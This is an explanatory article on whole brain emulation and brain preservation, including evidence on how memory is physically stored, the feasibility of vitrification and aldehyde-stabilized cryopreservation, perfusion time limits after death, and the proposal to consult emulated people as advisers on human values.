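# Whole brain emulation and brain preservation: feasibility, timelines and the use of emulated people as advisers

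## What brain emulation, brain preservation and idealised judgement mean

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks as the person did. Nobody has done it yet. Brain preservation is any method that keeps a brain's fine structure intact after death, so that someone could later read it or attempt a revival. People who die before emulation is possible could have their brains preserved in case it is developed later. An emulated person (also called an "upload" or "em") is the running copy of one human, with that human's memories and character.

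Idealised judgement, an idea from moral philosophy, is what a person would conclude with more information, more time and better conditions for thinking. One proposal is to preserve a person's brain, emulate that person, and let the emulated person think for a very long time about a hard question, such as what humanity should value. The conclusion would then serve as advice, or even as a goal for an AI.

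### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that passes electrical signals to other cells. Its cell body contains the nucleus, and its branched dendrites collect incoming signals. Its axon is a cable that carries the neuron's own signal away, and Kelly notes in *Neurons and Glia* that it can be more than a metre long. Other cells among the neurons, called glia, nourish them, insulate their axons and help regulate which new connections form.

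The signal is a spike, or action potential. *Action potentials and synapses*, an explainer from the Queensland Brain Institute, gives the usual figures. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Inputs from other neurons constantly raise and lower this voltage, and when their sum brings it to around −50 millivolts, the neuron fires, sending a pulse lasting about a millisecond down the axon.

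A synapse is the junction between the axon of one neuron and the dendrite of another. A gap of 20 to 40 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) separates the two cells. When a spike arrives, the axon releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and opens channels in the receiving cell. Depending on the chemical, this makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire.

Synapses also change with use, a property called synaptic plasticity. QBI's *What is synaptic plasticity?* compares the strength of a synapse to the volume of a conversation, which activity can turn up or down. The best-studied case is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength that follows activity. *Long-term potentiation* (Abraham, Bliss and colleagues, 2024) reviews fifty years of research and reports that the increase can last at least a year in rats, and that substantial evidence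 links plasticity to memory. A preserved brain is therefore a snapshot of something that was still changing when its owner died. To go on living, a copy needs both the snapshot and the update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change with experience over seconds to years.

The standard figures for a human brain are 86 billion neurons and over 100 trillion synapses. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a long technical survey of the field, give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses. The most precise estimate, 164 trillion give or take 17 per cent, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The neuron figure is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four male brains and calculated that so small a sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second team,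 led by Roberto Lent, used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and counted 62 to 72 billion, yet Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual number. The dispute matters little for brain emulation, since another ten billion neurons would hardly stop a project that could handle the rest. The animals that researchers practise on have far fewer neurons: about 300 in the roundworm *C. elegans*, 140,000 in a fruit fly and 70 million in a mouse.

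### Emulation and simulation

A simulation can use any method to reproduce a system's outputs, while an emulation must reproduce them by carrying out the same internal causal steps as the original, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues take these definitions from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical report that established the field's terminology.

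The 2025 survey illustrates the difference with a diary. A large language model trained on everything a person wrote in a diary will learn their style and opinions, perhaps well enough to fool friends. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist would either hold the memory, as a physical trace in its synapses, or report that it had none. A diary contains far less information than anyone would need to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. Better language models may guess the diarist's views more accurately, which is enough for many purposes, but they cannot recover a fact for which the diary contains no evidence.

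Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version. Suppose a system has state x(t) at time t. Given an input I, its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model of the system has its own state X(t), rule F for reaching the next state, and output function G. If the model starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs, it simulates the system. It emulates the system if, in addition, F = f when the model's states are matched one to one with the system's. A model that changes state by a different rule is therefore not an emulation, even if G makes its outputs match.

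Sandberg and Bostrom concede that brains very probably fail the strict test. Even a circuit of three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. They therefore propose a weaker standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. A model that meets this standard stays within the range of things the original might have done. This seems the right standard for an adviser, because nobody could expect an emulated person to produce the exact sentence the original would have spoken, when the original might have phrased it differently on another day.

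How much must a model contain before it deserves the word at all? Zanichelli and colleagues propose a floor, which they call a minimal brain emulation. In the summary on the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, it comes to five requirements:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate map of the connections, down to single synapses, constrains it.
- It represents a diversity of cell types.
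- Each neuron is at least a "point neuron", a simplified unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold.
- It runs at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

The survey defines "approximately all" as at least 90 per cent of neurons, while the website defines it as 95 per cent of neurons across 95 per cent of brain volume.

A model that passes this test is only a candidate. Its faithfulness, meaning how closely its predictions match measurements from the living brain, is a separate matter. A model could have every neuron and connection in the right place, get the strengths of the connections badly wrong, and still qualify. The five criteria also leave out plasticity, so a model whose synapse strengths never change could pass, although it could only react and never learn. Schons, a co-author of the survey, sets a stricter standard in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for general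 readers. Schons says any viable emulation must include changes in wiring due to activity, some non-neuronal cells, and modulating systems such as hormones, and that no existing model of any animal has all of these.

### How the 2008 roadmap framed the problem

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their report after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The workshop brought together neuroscientists, microscopists and computing experts, and deliberately did not cover ethics or personal identity. The report treated emulation as an engineering project with a definite goal, and divided it into three capabilities: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model.

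The central hypothesis of whole brain emulation is that one can copy a brain without a theory of how intelligence or consciousness arises. A complete database of the brain's parts, plus the local rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next, should be enough for the higher functions to emerge in the copy as they do in the original. Researchers would still need to understand the brain well enough to know which details to record and how to test the result.

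This only works if the list of parts can stop at some level of detail between atoms and whole brain regions. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore assume scale separation, meaning that at some such level the brain's larger-scale behaviour no longer depends on the finer workings underneath. Computers have this property, so a program can emulate an old machine by reproducing its bits and logic operations without simulating the currents in its transistors. Simulating a turbulent fluid, by contrast, requires computing the small eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains resembled turbulence in this respect.

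Small disturbances in the brain sometimes affect behaviour, which gives some reason to worry that an emulation could leave out details that matter. For example, experimenters can sway an animal's sensory decision by stimulating a single neuron. Any serious emulation would include individual neurons, so the greater concern would be chemistry inside the cell that steers behaviour and that no summary rule can capture. The workshop did not settle how much detail an emulation needs. In an informal poll, most participants thought the right level lay between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations within each part of a cell. Two hoped a coarser model would be enough, and two suspected that the first emulations would have to go down to the level of protein complexes. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the answer to come from trial and error on small pieces of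 nervous tissue.

Emulation also assumes that a computer can calculate whatever in brain activity affects behaviour, and that researchers can understand the brain's individual components well enough to model them. It must be possible to build a computer that can run the resulting model, and the simulated brain must behave properly with only a rough model of the body. Few of these assumptions are philosophical. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that an emulation could perform ordinary human jobs without anyone settling what consciousness is.

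The roadmap also ranks degrees of success. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without being anyone in particular. An "individual" emulation would keep most of the memories and skills of one brain, and its activity would resemble that brain's more than any other's. The higher levels are copies that could fill the person's social role, that are conscious, or that count as the same person. The roadmap sets these aside as too hard to test. The "individual" standard is rather low for an adviser, because few people would want advice from a badly damaged copy of someone, even though it might still resemble that person more than anyone else.

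### The steps from a brain to an adviser

With preservation at one end and consultation at the other, the roadmap's three capabilities become a chain of six steps.

1. Preserve. Soon after death, or at the point of it, technicians stop the tissue from decaying. They can use fixation, in which chemicals (usually aldehydes) cross-link the proteins and lock everything in place, or vitrification, which cools the tissue to a glass-like solid while antifreeze chemicals keep ice crystals from forming, or both.
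2. Scan. Microscopes image the whole brain finely enough to show individual synapses. With present methods this means cutting the brain into very thin sections, which destroys it.
3. Trace. Software, with people checking it, follows every neuron through the images and records where it meets others. The product is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses that join them.
4. Model. Researchers turn the map into equations, with a strength for each synapse, a type for each cell and update rules for both.
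5. Run. A computer steps the model through time, together with some kind of simulated body and surroundings.
6. Consult. Living people, or an AI, put questions to the emulated person and decide how much weight the answers carry.

For now, someone who only wants to preserve a brain needs just the first step and secure storage, because the later steps can wait for decades. But the tissue must contain whatever the later steps will need, and nobody can fully check that until those steps exist. The best check available now is whether the tissue is traceable, meaning that an observer can follow every synapse back to the neurons it joins.

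Using an emulated person as an adviser requires all six, though storage may not need to be long. If scanning and modelling were ready when a volunteer died, the brain could go straight from fixation to the microscope. This use also requires more from the modelling step than many scientific uses would. An adviser who is to think about a problem for years must remember last week's arguments, so a model with frozen weights would be useless, and the update rules have to be right over long periods.

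A further difficulty with preserved human brains is the lack of recordings from when they were alive. The pipeline that Zanichelli and colleagues describe begins with recordings of the living brain's activity, which researchers use to set the model's parameters and to test it. In people, such recordings cover at most some hundreds of neurons at a time, and for a brain already in storage there will usually be none. Researchers must then infer how each neuron behaved from its structure and chemistry alone, which is still an unsolved problem in much smaller brains.

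### Idealised judgement, and why anyone would want an emulated person to supply it

A person's idealised judgement is the decision they would reach under better conditions, such as with more time, information and rest. Suppose a woman has until Friday to decide whether her father should move into a care home. She has seen one home, has slept badly for a month and is angry with her brother. She says yes. Her idealised judgement is what she would have decided if she had had until the spring, visited five homes, rested, and spent a weekend talking it over with her father. It might also be yes. Whatever the answer, it would be her own judgement, unlike a social worker's opinion, however expert. Most people give this kind of judgement some authority over hurried judgement, which is why they tell each other to sleep on decisions.

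The woman can make a fair guess at what she would have decided by spring, but nobody can guess what they would think about the proper aims of humanity after a thousand years of study, and nobody lives long enough to find out. An emulated person might, because they need not age and a computer could run the emulation faster than a brain, fitting a lot of subjective time (time as the emulated person experiences it) into a short period of calendar time. The operators could also save a copy before each stage and go back to it, or have several copies work separately and see whether they agree.

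Any list of human values written for an AI to pursue will leave things out, much as the diary does. Indirect normativity avoids the list by giving the AI a goal that refers to the result of a process, such as a person's long reflection. An emulation would let that process actually happen, starting from everything the person cares about, written down or not. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo mostly about whether emulations could arrive in time to make the development of superintelligence safer, mentions two similar longer-term roles. Emulations might take part in a long reflection, a proposed period in which people settle major questions of value before doing anything irreversible, or provide a "ground-truth" for what humans value.

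The weakness in the definition is the phrase "better conditions for thinking". The woman might decide one way after a weekend with her father and the other way after a weekend with her brother, though either weekend would leave her better informed. An emulated person would face the same problem over centuries, with surroundings, company and reading chosen by someone else, and those choices could shape the conclusion as much as the person's own values.

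## Which physical features of a brain hold memory and character

Brain preservation can save a person's long-term memories and character only if these have a lasting physical form. The brain's electrical activity stops at death or soon after, so anything that existed only as activity is lost before preservation begins.

The leading account of how the brain stores long-term memory is the structural view, that it depends mainly on which neurons connect and how strongly. If this is right, a map of the synapses and their strengths would contain most of what matters. On rival views, at least part of memory is stored in the chemistry inside cells, or in other features that a wiring map omits. There is good evidence that memory survives without brain activity, but much weaker evidence about which structure stores it.

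Nearly all of this research concerns memory, and few experiments address character directly. Character presumably depends on the same connections, and also on the chemistry that controls how readily neurons fire and change with experience.

### Patients whose brains went silent

Surgeons repairing the aorta, the main artery from the heart, sometimes have to stop a patient's circulation. They cool the patient first, because a cold brain needs far less oxygen. In *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001) monitored 109 such patients and found that the brain's electrical activity was no longer detectable at 17.8 °C on average. Patients varied a lot, and only 60 per cent had no detectable activity by the time they had reached 18 °C or been cooled for 30 minutes.

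If memories existed only as continuing activity, people should wake from deep hypothermic circulatory arrest without any. *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs* (Percy, Widman and colleagues, 2009) reports on a questionnaire sent to 45 patients with mentally demanding jobs, of whom 29 replied. Their circulation had stopped for 27 minutes on average. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change" since before surgery, the patients rated themselves 3.01 on average, and their informants, usually a spouse, rated them 3.00. The corresponding scores were 3.09 and 3.03 for a control group of 21 people who had aortic surgery without the deep cooling and arrest.

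Questionnaires filled in after the event are weak evidence, and patients who did badly may have been less likely to reply. CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* summarises a study that tested patients before and after surgery. It found some decline in memory in 11 of 29 patients who had circulatory arrest and 13 of 33 who did not, which suggests that heart surgery in general was the cause. Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects of Body Temperature During Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Trial (GOT ICE)*, randomised 282 patients to three temperature ranges. Those cooled to 20 °C or below kept their verbal memory better than those in the warmest group, but surgeons kept blood flowing to the brain throughout, so the trial does not isolate the effect of stopping the brain's electrical activity.

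The brain's electrical activity may not always stop completely. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, a 2025 feasibility study, detected slow brain waves during the arrest in three of the nine patients with usable recordings. A few slow waves probably could not store a lifetime of memories, so the conclusion that long-term memory does not need continuous normal activity still stands. These operations cannot show whether memories are stored in wiring or molecules, because a cooled brain keeps both.

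### Tagging and reactivating memory cells

An engram is the physical trace that a memory leaves. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, found a way to activate one in mice. They used the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories. They engineered the mice so that any cell there that was active during a chosen period made a light-sensitive channel, and light from an implanted fibre could later make that cell fire. A drug in the mice's food blocked this tagging at all other times.

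The researchers took the mice off the drug, gave them foot shocks in one chamber, and put them back on it. They then placed the mice in a different chamber, where they had no reason to be afraid. When the light came on, the 12 mice froze, a sign of fear, about 15 per cent of the time. Freezing rose to about 25 per cent in mice with a shorter tagging period, which labelled fewer irrelevant cells, and to about 35 per cent in mice with fibres on both sides of the brain. Mice typically freeze about 60 per cent of the time when returned to the place where they were shocked.

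Light did not cause this freezing in 12 control mice that had explored the chamber without shocks, or in 12 shocked mice whose tagged cells lacked the light-sensitive channel. It also did not cause freezing in five mice whose cells had been tagged in a harmless place, although they had been shocked elsewhere. So the freezing depended on reactivating the cells that had been active during the frightening experience.

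This identifies cells that can trigger a memory, but not which feature of those cells stores it. Strengthening synapses requires new proteins, so researchers can test its role by blocking protein production. Mice given a drug that does this just after training seem to have forgotten the shock the next day, and their tagged cells lack the usual strengthened synapses. Yet light on those cells can still make the mice freeze. The researchers who discovered this proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while strong synapses are needed to retrieve it in the normal way. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* (2022) objects that strengthened synapses cannot be necessary even for retrieval, since a reminder can sometimes bring back a memory lost after such drugs.

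The original finding may also depend on the dose. *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* (2026) combined two blocking drugs and found that they impaired recall by artificial stimulation as well as natural recall. Earlier work by the same team had abolished artificial recall by blocking protein production for six hours. If a thorough enough block removes the memory, the mice that recovered theirs may have had an incomplete block. This bears on whether a list of connections could be enough for an emulation, or whether the scan must also capture their strengths.

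### What a memory looks like under the microscope

In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the physical trace of a memory by tagging cells that were active while mice learned to fear a place. A week later, they used electron microscopes to reconstruct blocks of hippocampus with about 200,000 synapses each. According to the classic theory, often summarized as "fire together, wire together", the tagged cells should have become especially well connected to one another.

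The researchers found no strong preference of that kind. Tagged and untagged cells also had almost the same number of synaptic sites along their branches. But the tagged cells' axons had more multisynaptic boutons, which are swellings where one axon contacts several dendrites. These boutons connected to cells whether or not those cells had been active during learning. Some individual synapses had also grown.

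This supports the structural view, since learning left a visible mark on the wiring a week later. It also counts against the idea that a memory can be found by looking for a tight cluster of interconnected cells. The team knew in advance which cells to examine, and the changes they report are averages over many cells. Reading the content of a memory is much harder than detecting such changes. In a journal club on the same paper, the Carboncopies Foundation (2025) presents the work as part of a "Memory Decoding Challenge", which aims to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses.

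### The case for molecules

The best-known evidence for memory storage inside cells comes from the sea snail *Aplysia*. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (2018), Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues trained snails until they showed lasting sensitisation, an exaggerated response to stimulation. They then injected untrained snails with RNA, a molecule that cells make from their genes, taken from the trained snails' nervous systems. The untrained snails became sensitised too. The effect required DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that can change which genes a cell uses. The RNA also made sensory neurons, but not motor neurons, more excitable in a dish.

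No synapse passed from one snail to the other, so molecules must have carried something. But sensitisation, the strengthening of a reflex, is about the simplest form of memory. A molecule that makes a whole class of neurons more excitable could produce it without recording anything as specific as a route through a maze. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) acknowledge that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but argue that conclusive evidence is still missing. Glanzman also co-wrote the snail study.

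Cooling poses another problem for the simplest structural view. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions from the receiving cell. In mature hippocampal neurons, these spines disappear when the tissue is chilled and reappear in the same places when it warms up. Something other than the spine must therefore mark its location, at least for a while. Some of the information may also be stored in the ion channels that set a neuron's excitability, the insulation around axons, or the mesh of molecules surrounding some cells. Several of these could work together or hold copies of the same information.

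If molecules hold part of memory, preservation might still succeed, because fixation locks most proteins in place. But a scan that mapped only which neurons connect would leave those molecules out.

### What neuroscientists believe

The spine result and the list of candidates both come from *What are memories made of?*, a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) published in *PLOS ONE*. In 2024 they invited researchers who had published on engrams or related topics, of whom 33 responded (12.1 per cent of those reached), and people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference, of whom 279 responded (7.3 per cent). Of these 312 people, 230 finished the survey. The invitation did not reveal the specific questions, which reduces the risk that mainly enthusiasts for brain preservation replied, but such low response rates are still a reason for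 caution.

Most respondents took the structural view, with 70.5 per cent agreeing that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". Only 45.6 per cent thought it possible in principle to read even one specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain that included every biomolecule, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. Asked what else might be needed, 46.5 per cent chose recordings of changing brain activity and 43 per cent chose information about the animal's experiences. Some respondents may think that the snapshot contains all the information but that nobody could interpret it without such additional data.

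The survey also asked how likely it is that a brain successfully preserved by fixation followed by vitrification would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 75 per cent and 10 per cent, and few were near the median. Engram researchers gave a lower median than the conference group (30 against 50 per cent), but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

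For a complete emulation that reproduces the animal's memory-driven behaviour, the median probability was 40 per cent if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they had recorded the animal itself. Oddly, a complete emulation got almost the same probability as decoding a few memories, which should be much easier. Either respondents expect the information to survive all together or not at all, or they did not think hard about the difference. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that some respondents described their answers as "wild speculation".

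### An information budget

If the structural view is right, we can estimate how much information a scan must recover. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. A synapse joins two neurons, so its address takes 74 bits. Recording its strength at one of 256 levels takes another 8 bits, for a total of 82 bits, or about 10 bytes. A list of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses would therefore take up about 1 to 10 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

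The images needed to produce that list are far larger. Dividing a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres into cubes 10 nanometres across gives 1.2 × 10²¹ cubes. At one byte each, that is over a million petabytes. Most of those bytes show the inside of a cell or a stretch of axon, which is used only to trace where the axon ends.

| Contents | Calculation | Petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Connections and strengths | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 82 bits | 1 to 10 |
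| DNA methylation in every neuron | 86 billion neurons × 28 million sites × 1 bit | about 300 |
| Raw images | 1.2 × 10²¹ cubes × 1 byte | about 1,200,000 |

The methylation row roughly illustrates how much data the molecular view could add, using the approximate number of sites in one copy of the human genome where methylation usually occurs. The problem with recording molecules is that ordinary electron microscope images do not show them. Storage is not the problem, because even the methylation data would be small next to the images.

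The first row is an upper estimate, since neurons connect mostly to their neighbours and a more compact format could shorten the addresses. It is still far more data than a person's DNA could supply. The genome's three billion letters take up about 0.75 gigabytes, less than a millionth of a petabyte. Nobody could therefore regrow a lost set of connections from a DNA sample, however well they understood development.

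### Destroyed information and information that is hard to read

A memory can survive in a brain that seems to have lost it. Mice, like people, forget what happened in infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), researchers tagged cells while 17-day-old mice learned to fear a chamber. When the mice were 63 days old, shining light on those cells made the animals freeze. They had only lost access to the memory, but a test of ordinary recall would have suggested that it was gone.

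McKenzie, Thorn and colleagues (2024), in *Cryopreservation of brain cell structure*, reviewed 97 studies of brain tissue stored cold without fixation. Growing ice pushes structures aside, ruptures membranes and lets molecules leak out of cells. Some of this damage is predictable, because ice tends to spread along blood vessels, and software might one day infer where the displaced pieces were originally. In the worst cases, though, large crystals leave the original arrangement unrecognisable.

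A damaged brain can be reconstructed only if different original brains would have been left with different damage. Suppose ice cuts 20 axons, leaving 20 stumps on each side of a gap. If the stumps differ in thickness or chemistry, a patient enough observer could match them. If they are all alike, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to join them, and the 61 bits of information needed to identify the original one can't be deduced from the stumps, however intelligent the observer.

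A superintelligence would surely notice clues that human microscopists miss, and it could use other brains to guess what the damaged area looks like in a typical brain. That would help with features that people share. Where the tissue no longer records what was particular to this person, the AI could only fill in something plausible, like the language model trained on the diary. Copies of the lost information elsewhere in the brain might help. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* (2022) shows that one memory involves many areas, but each area may hold a different part of the memory, in which case losing an area would still mean losing that part.

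Song (2026), in *Less Dead*, makes a similar point about conventional cryonics, the freezing or vitrification of people without fixation. Physics may never destroy information, but information that has left the body as heat or leaked fluid can't practically be used to revive the person. Song doubts that enough remains after conventional cryonics for even a superintelligence to revive someone. Song also founded Nectome, which sells a rival method using fixation, and claims that on current theories of neuroscience this method preserves everything needed for revival. The neuroscientists in the survey were much less confident. Their median estimate was a 41 per cent chance of recovering even some memories from a brain they were told to assume was successfully preserved.

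## Preserving a brain after death

Brain cells start to break down within minutes after blood stops reaching them. To preserve the brain's fine structure, technicians must quickly get protective chemicals into every part of the brain. A human brain is too thick for chemicals to soak in from the outside in time, so the fast methods use perfusion, which means pumping fluid through the brain's blood vessels.

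Conventional cryonics pumps cryoprotectants, antifreeze chemicals that prevent ice, into the brain. Newer methods pump in a fixative first, and the evidence for them is better. In samples from rabbit, pig and rat brains preserved this way, the connections between neurons could be traced. Nobody has yet shown the same for a whole human brain, mainly because the procedure must begin so soon after the heart stops.

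### Vitrification without fixation

In conventional cryonics, technicians replace the blood with a cryoprotectant solution and cool the body to −196 °C with liquid nitrogen. The tissue vitrifies only if the solution is concentrated enough.

The main damage comes from dehydration. The walls of the brain's blood vessels let water through faster than cryoprotectants. M22, a common cryoprotectant solution, has an osmotic concentration about 100 times that of blood plasma, so it draws water out of the tissue. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, an essay whose author has argued for fixation, reports that a brain can lose half its weight or more this way. It also reports that practitioners currently take the shrinkage as a sign that perfusion went well.

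*Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* (Fahy et al., 2026) examined what this does to the connections between neurons. The team perfused rabbit brains with M22 for an hour, vitrified and rewarmed them, and then fixed them for microscopy. They saw no ice damage and could recognise synapses, but the shrinkage obscured the finer anatomy. In other rabbits, they partly washed out the M22 before fixing the brain. Diluting it to 3 moles per litre made neurons and synapses well defined again. Diluting it to 1 mole per litre left some neurons looking as if they had exploded, which the team attributes to removing the chemicals too fast. They report a gentler method that avoids this, but have not yet published the data.

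The preprint's human evidence comes from one 73-year-old man who died of cancer. His brain had been short of oxygen for two days before his death, and perfusion began three hours after it. The team took small samples of his cortex, kept them in liquid nitrogen for four years, and found mostly intact cells and synapses with no sign of ice. Some samples regained normal cell shapes when partly rehydrated, but the team examined them only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether the wiring is traceable. In the electron microscope images, the tissue is still shrunken, and the compression could hide torn membranes. The preprint therefore shows that technicians can vitrify at least parts of a human brain without ice hours after death, but it does not show that the connections survive.

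Vitrified tissue can sometimes work again after rewarming, unlike fixed tissue. *Scientists Successfully Freeze and Rewarm Mouse Brain Slices*, an article on the news site Lifespan.io, describes experiments by Alexander German and colleagues in Erlangen. They stored slices of mouse hippocampus at −150 °C for between ten minutes and seven days. After rewarming, the slices used 22 per cent less oxygen than fresh ones. The cryoprotectants caused all of this reduction, since slices treated with them but not cooled showed the same drop. The density and length of dendritic spines had not changed, and the synapses still transmitted signals, though somewhat weakly.

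The rewarmed synapses could also still undergo long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength. This goes beyond the earlier study *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification*, which found good structure and a near-normal balance of potassium and sodium. Whole mouse brains were much harder to preserve because they shrank. In one of three attempts, the final protocol produced tissue good enough to test, and the team tested only the type of neuron that had done best in the slices.

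Long-term potentiation shows that a rewarmed synapse can still change, but not that it kept the strength it had before cooling, which an old memory would depend on. The tissue also came from laboratory mice, which did not go through the long decline and delay that come with most human deaths, and a human brain weighs roughly 3,000 times as much as a mouse's. The results matter most to people who hope for biological revival. Emulation would destroy the tissue during scanning, so whether its structure can be traced matters more than whether the cells could work again.

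### Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation

Aurelia Song developed aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation at 21st Century Medicine, where Fahy works, and the two published it in 2015. The procedure has four steps.

1. Washout. A pump replaces the blood with a clear solution, because leftover blood would block the small vessels.
2. Fixation. The pump delivers glutaraldehyde, which passes easily through membranes, reacts with proteins in seconds and sets the tissue into a tough gel.
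3. Loading. Over several hours, technicians raise the concentration of cryoprotectant. Song found that going slowly was not enough to prevent shrinkage, and had to add a step that makes the vessel walls more permeable.
4. Cold storage. In the original version, technicians cool the brain to −135 °C, at which point it is a solid glass.

Fixing the brain first allows time to load the cryoprotectant slowly, because the tissue no longer decays. McKenzie and colleagues add that fixation reduces the damage from dehydration and may stabilise the blood vessels, so that the cryoprotectant reaches more of the brain. But fixation also cross-links proteins, which stops them working. It is lethal by any current medical standard, and nobody knows how to reverse it throughout a brain.

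The main independent test of the method was the Brain Preservation Prize. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who maps neural wiring, founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010 and raised $100,000 for the prize. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* gives the central requirement as preserving the connectome of a whole large mammal brain. Entrants also had to show that the brain would very likely last at least 100 years. A smaller award covered animals such as rabbits.

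*Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (Song, 2026) describes how the judging worked. Hayworth spent three days watching Song preserve, vitrify and rewarm the brains of a rabbit and a pig. The samples were sealed with tamper-proof stickers whenever they were out of sight. Hayworth then cut and imaged them himself at Janelia, the research campus where he works.

Nobody could image a whole brain at the necessary resolution, so Hayworth took many random samples from different regions. An ion beam shaved off one thin layer at a time while an electron microscope photographed each new surface. This produced three-dimensional images made of cubes 8 or 16 nanometres across. A synapse is about 100 nanometres wide, so it spans about six of the larger cubes. Hayworth and Sebastian Seung, another specialist in neural wiring, traced neurons through the images and agreed that the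 brains qualified. Song won the large-mammal prize in 2018, and the Foundation released the images and data files for anyone to check.

This is strong evidence that the method can preserve wiring under laboratory conditions. In 2024, the review *Structural brain preservation* still called it the only technique that had both been shown to preserve a mammal's connectome and had an accepted argument that storage could last a century. But the rabbit and the pig were alive and anaesthetised when the pumps took over from their hearts, so fixative replaced the blood flowing to their brains with almost no break. Doing the same to a person would kill them, and Song knows of no end-of-life law that allows it.

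### The first minutes after death

Song originally hoped that human brains would stay preservable for about two hours after death, which would have allowed teams to work with ordinary hospices. The evidence from donated human brains ruled this out. The best of them came from a 46-year-old man with motor neurone disease, who had chosen an assisted death and donated his body to research. Perfusion began about 90 minutes after he died, and some regions of his brain received no fluid. Even in a region that did, microscope images showed swelling around the capillaries and worryingly indistinct tissue. Hayworth reviewed the images and did not think the tissue was traceable. Song has preserved other human brains after an appreciable delay and says the same of all of them.

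According to *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026), material inside the brain's blood vessels blocks them, swollen cells squeeze them from outside, cells in their walls contract, and eventually the walls break down. Fluid then flows only through the vessels that are still open and doesn't reach parts of the brain.

Song's company, Nectome, returned to animal experiments to find out how much delay a brain could tolerate. *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, a March 2026 preprint by Song, LaVergne and Wróbel, describes adapting the method to pigs whose hearts had already stopped. It reports that the preserved brains were traceable, and estimates that washout must begin within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest.

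That limit depends on very few animals. Kalfus, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* that it comes from one success after 13.8 minutes and two failures, after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. The preprint attributes the failures to the delay. A reader commenting on *Less Dead*, Song's announcement of the service, counted five pigs in all and blamed the first two failures on misplaced tubes. If these are the same two pigs, the misplaced tubes may have caused the delay, but they could also have spoiled the perfusion directly. Nectome uses a stricter limit of 12 minutes, based on rat experiments. Song says that at 16 minutes half the brain fails to perfuse.

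Kalfus and colleagues reviewed 60 studies, nearly all of them in animals, and found that perfusion gets worse the longer it is delayed. In one experiment on rabbits, a suspension of black carbon filled the whole brain when circulation had been stopped for less than 5 minutes, but missed about half of it after 15 minutes. Results varied too much between laboratories to show a sharp limit, with the carbon reaching anywhere from about 5 to 90 per cent of the brain after 15 minutes.

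Treatment before the heart stops can also extend the limit. When rabbits were given mannitol, which draws water out of tissue, before a 15-minute stoppage, 8 per cent of the brain was unfilled, compared with 51 per cent in untreated rabbits. Piglets cooled to 18 °C still had measurable blood flow in every brain region after an hour without circulation. In one human brain bank, fixative reached at least some regions six to eight days after death, but this is weak evidence of traceability because the tissue had been decaying all that time.

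The review's most important finding for would-be clients is that nobody has replicated a protocol that reliably perfuses nearly the whole brain after any given delay. Kalfus and colleagues have high confidence in this finding, which also applies to Nectome's protocol. All four authors work for brain preservation organisations, two of them at Nectome, and these employers disagree about how long the delay can be.

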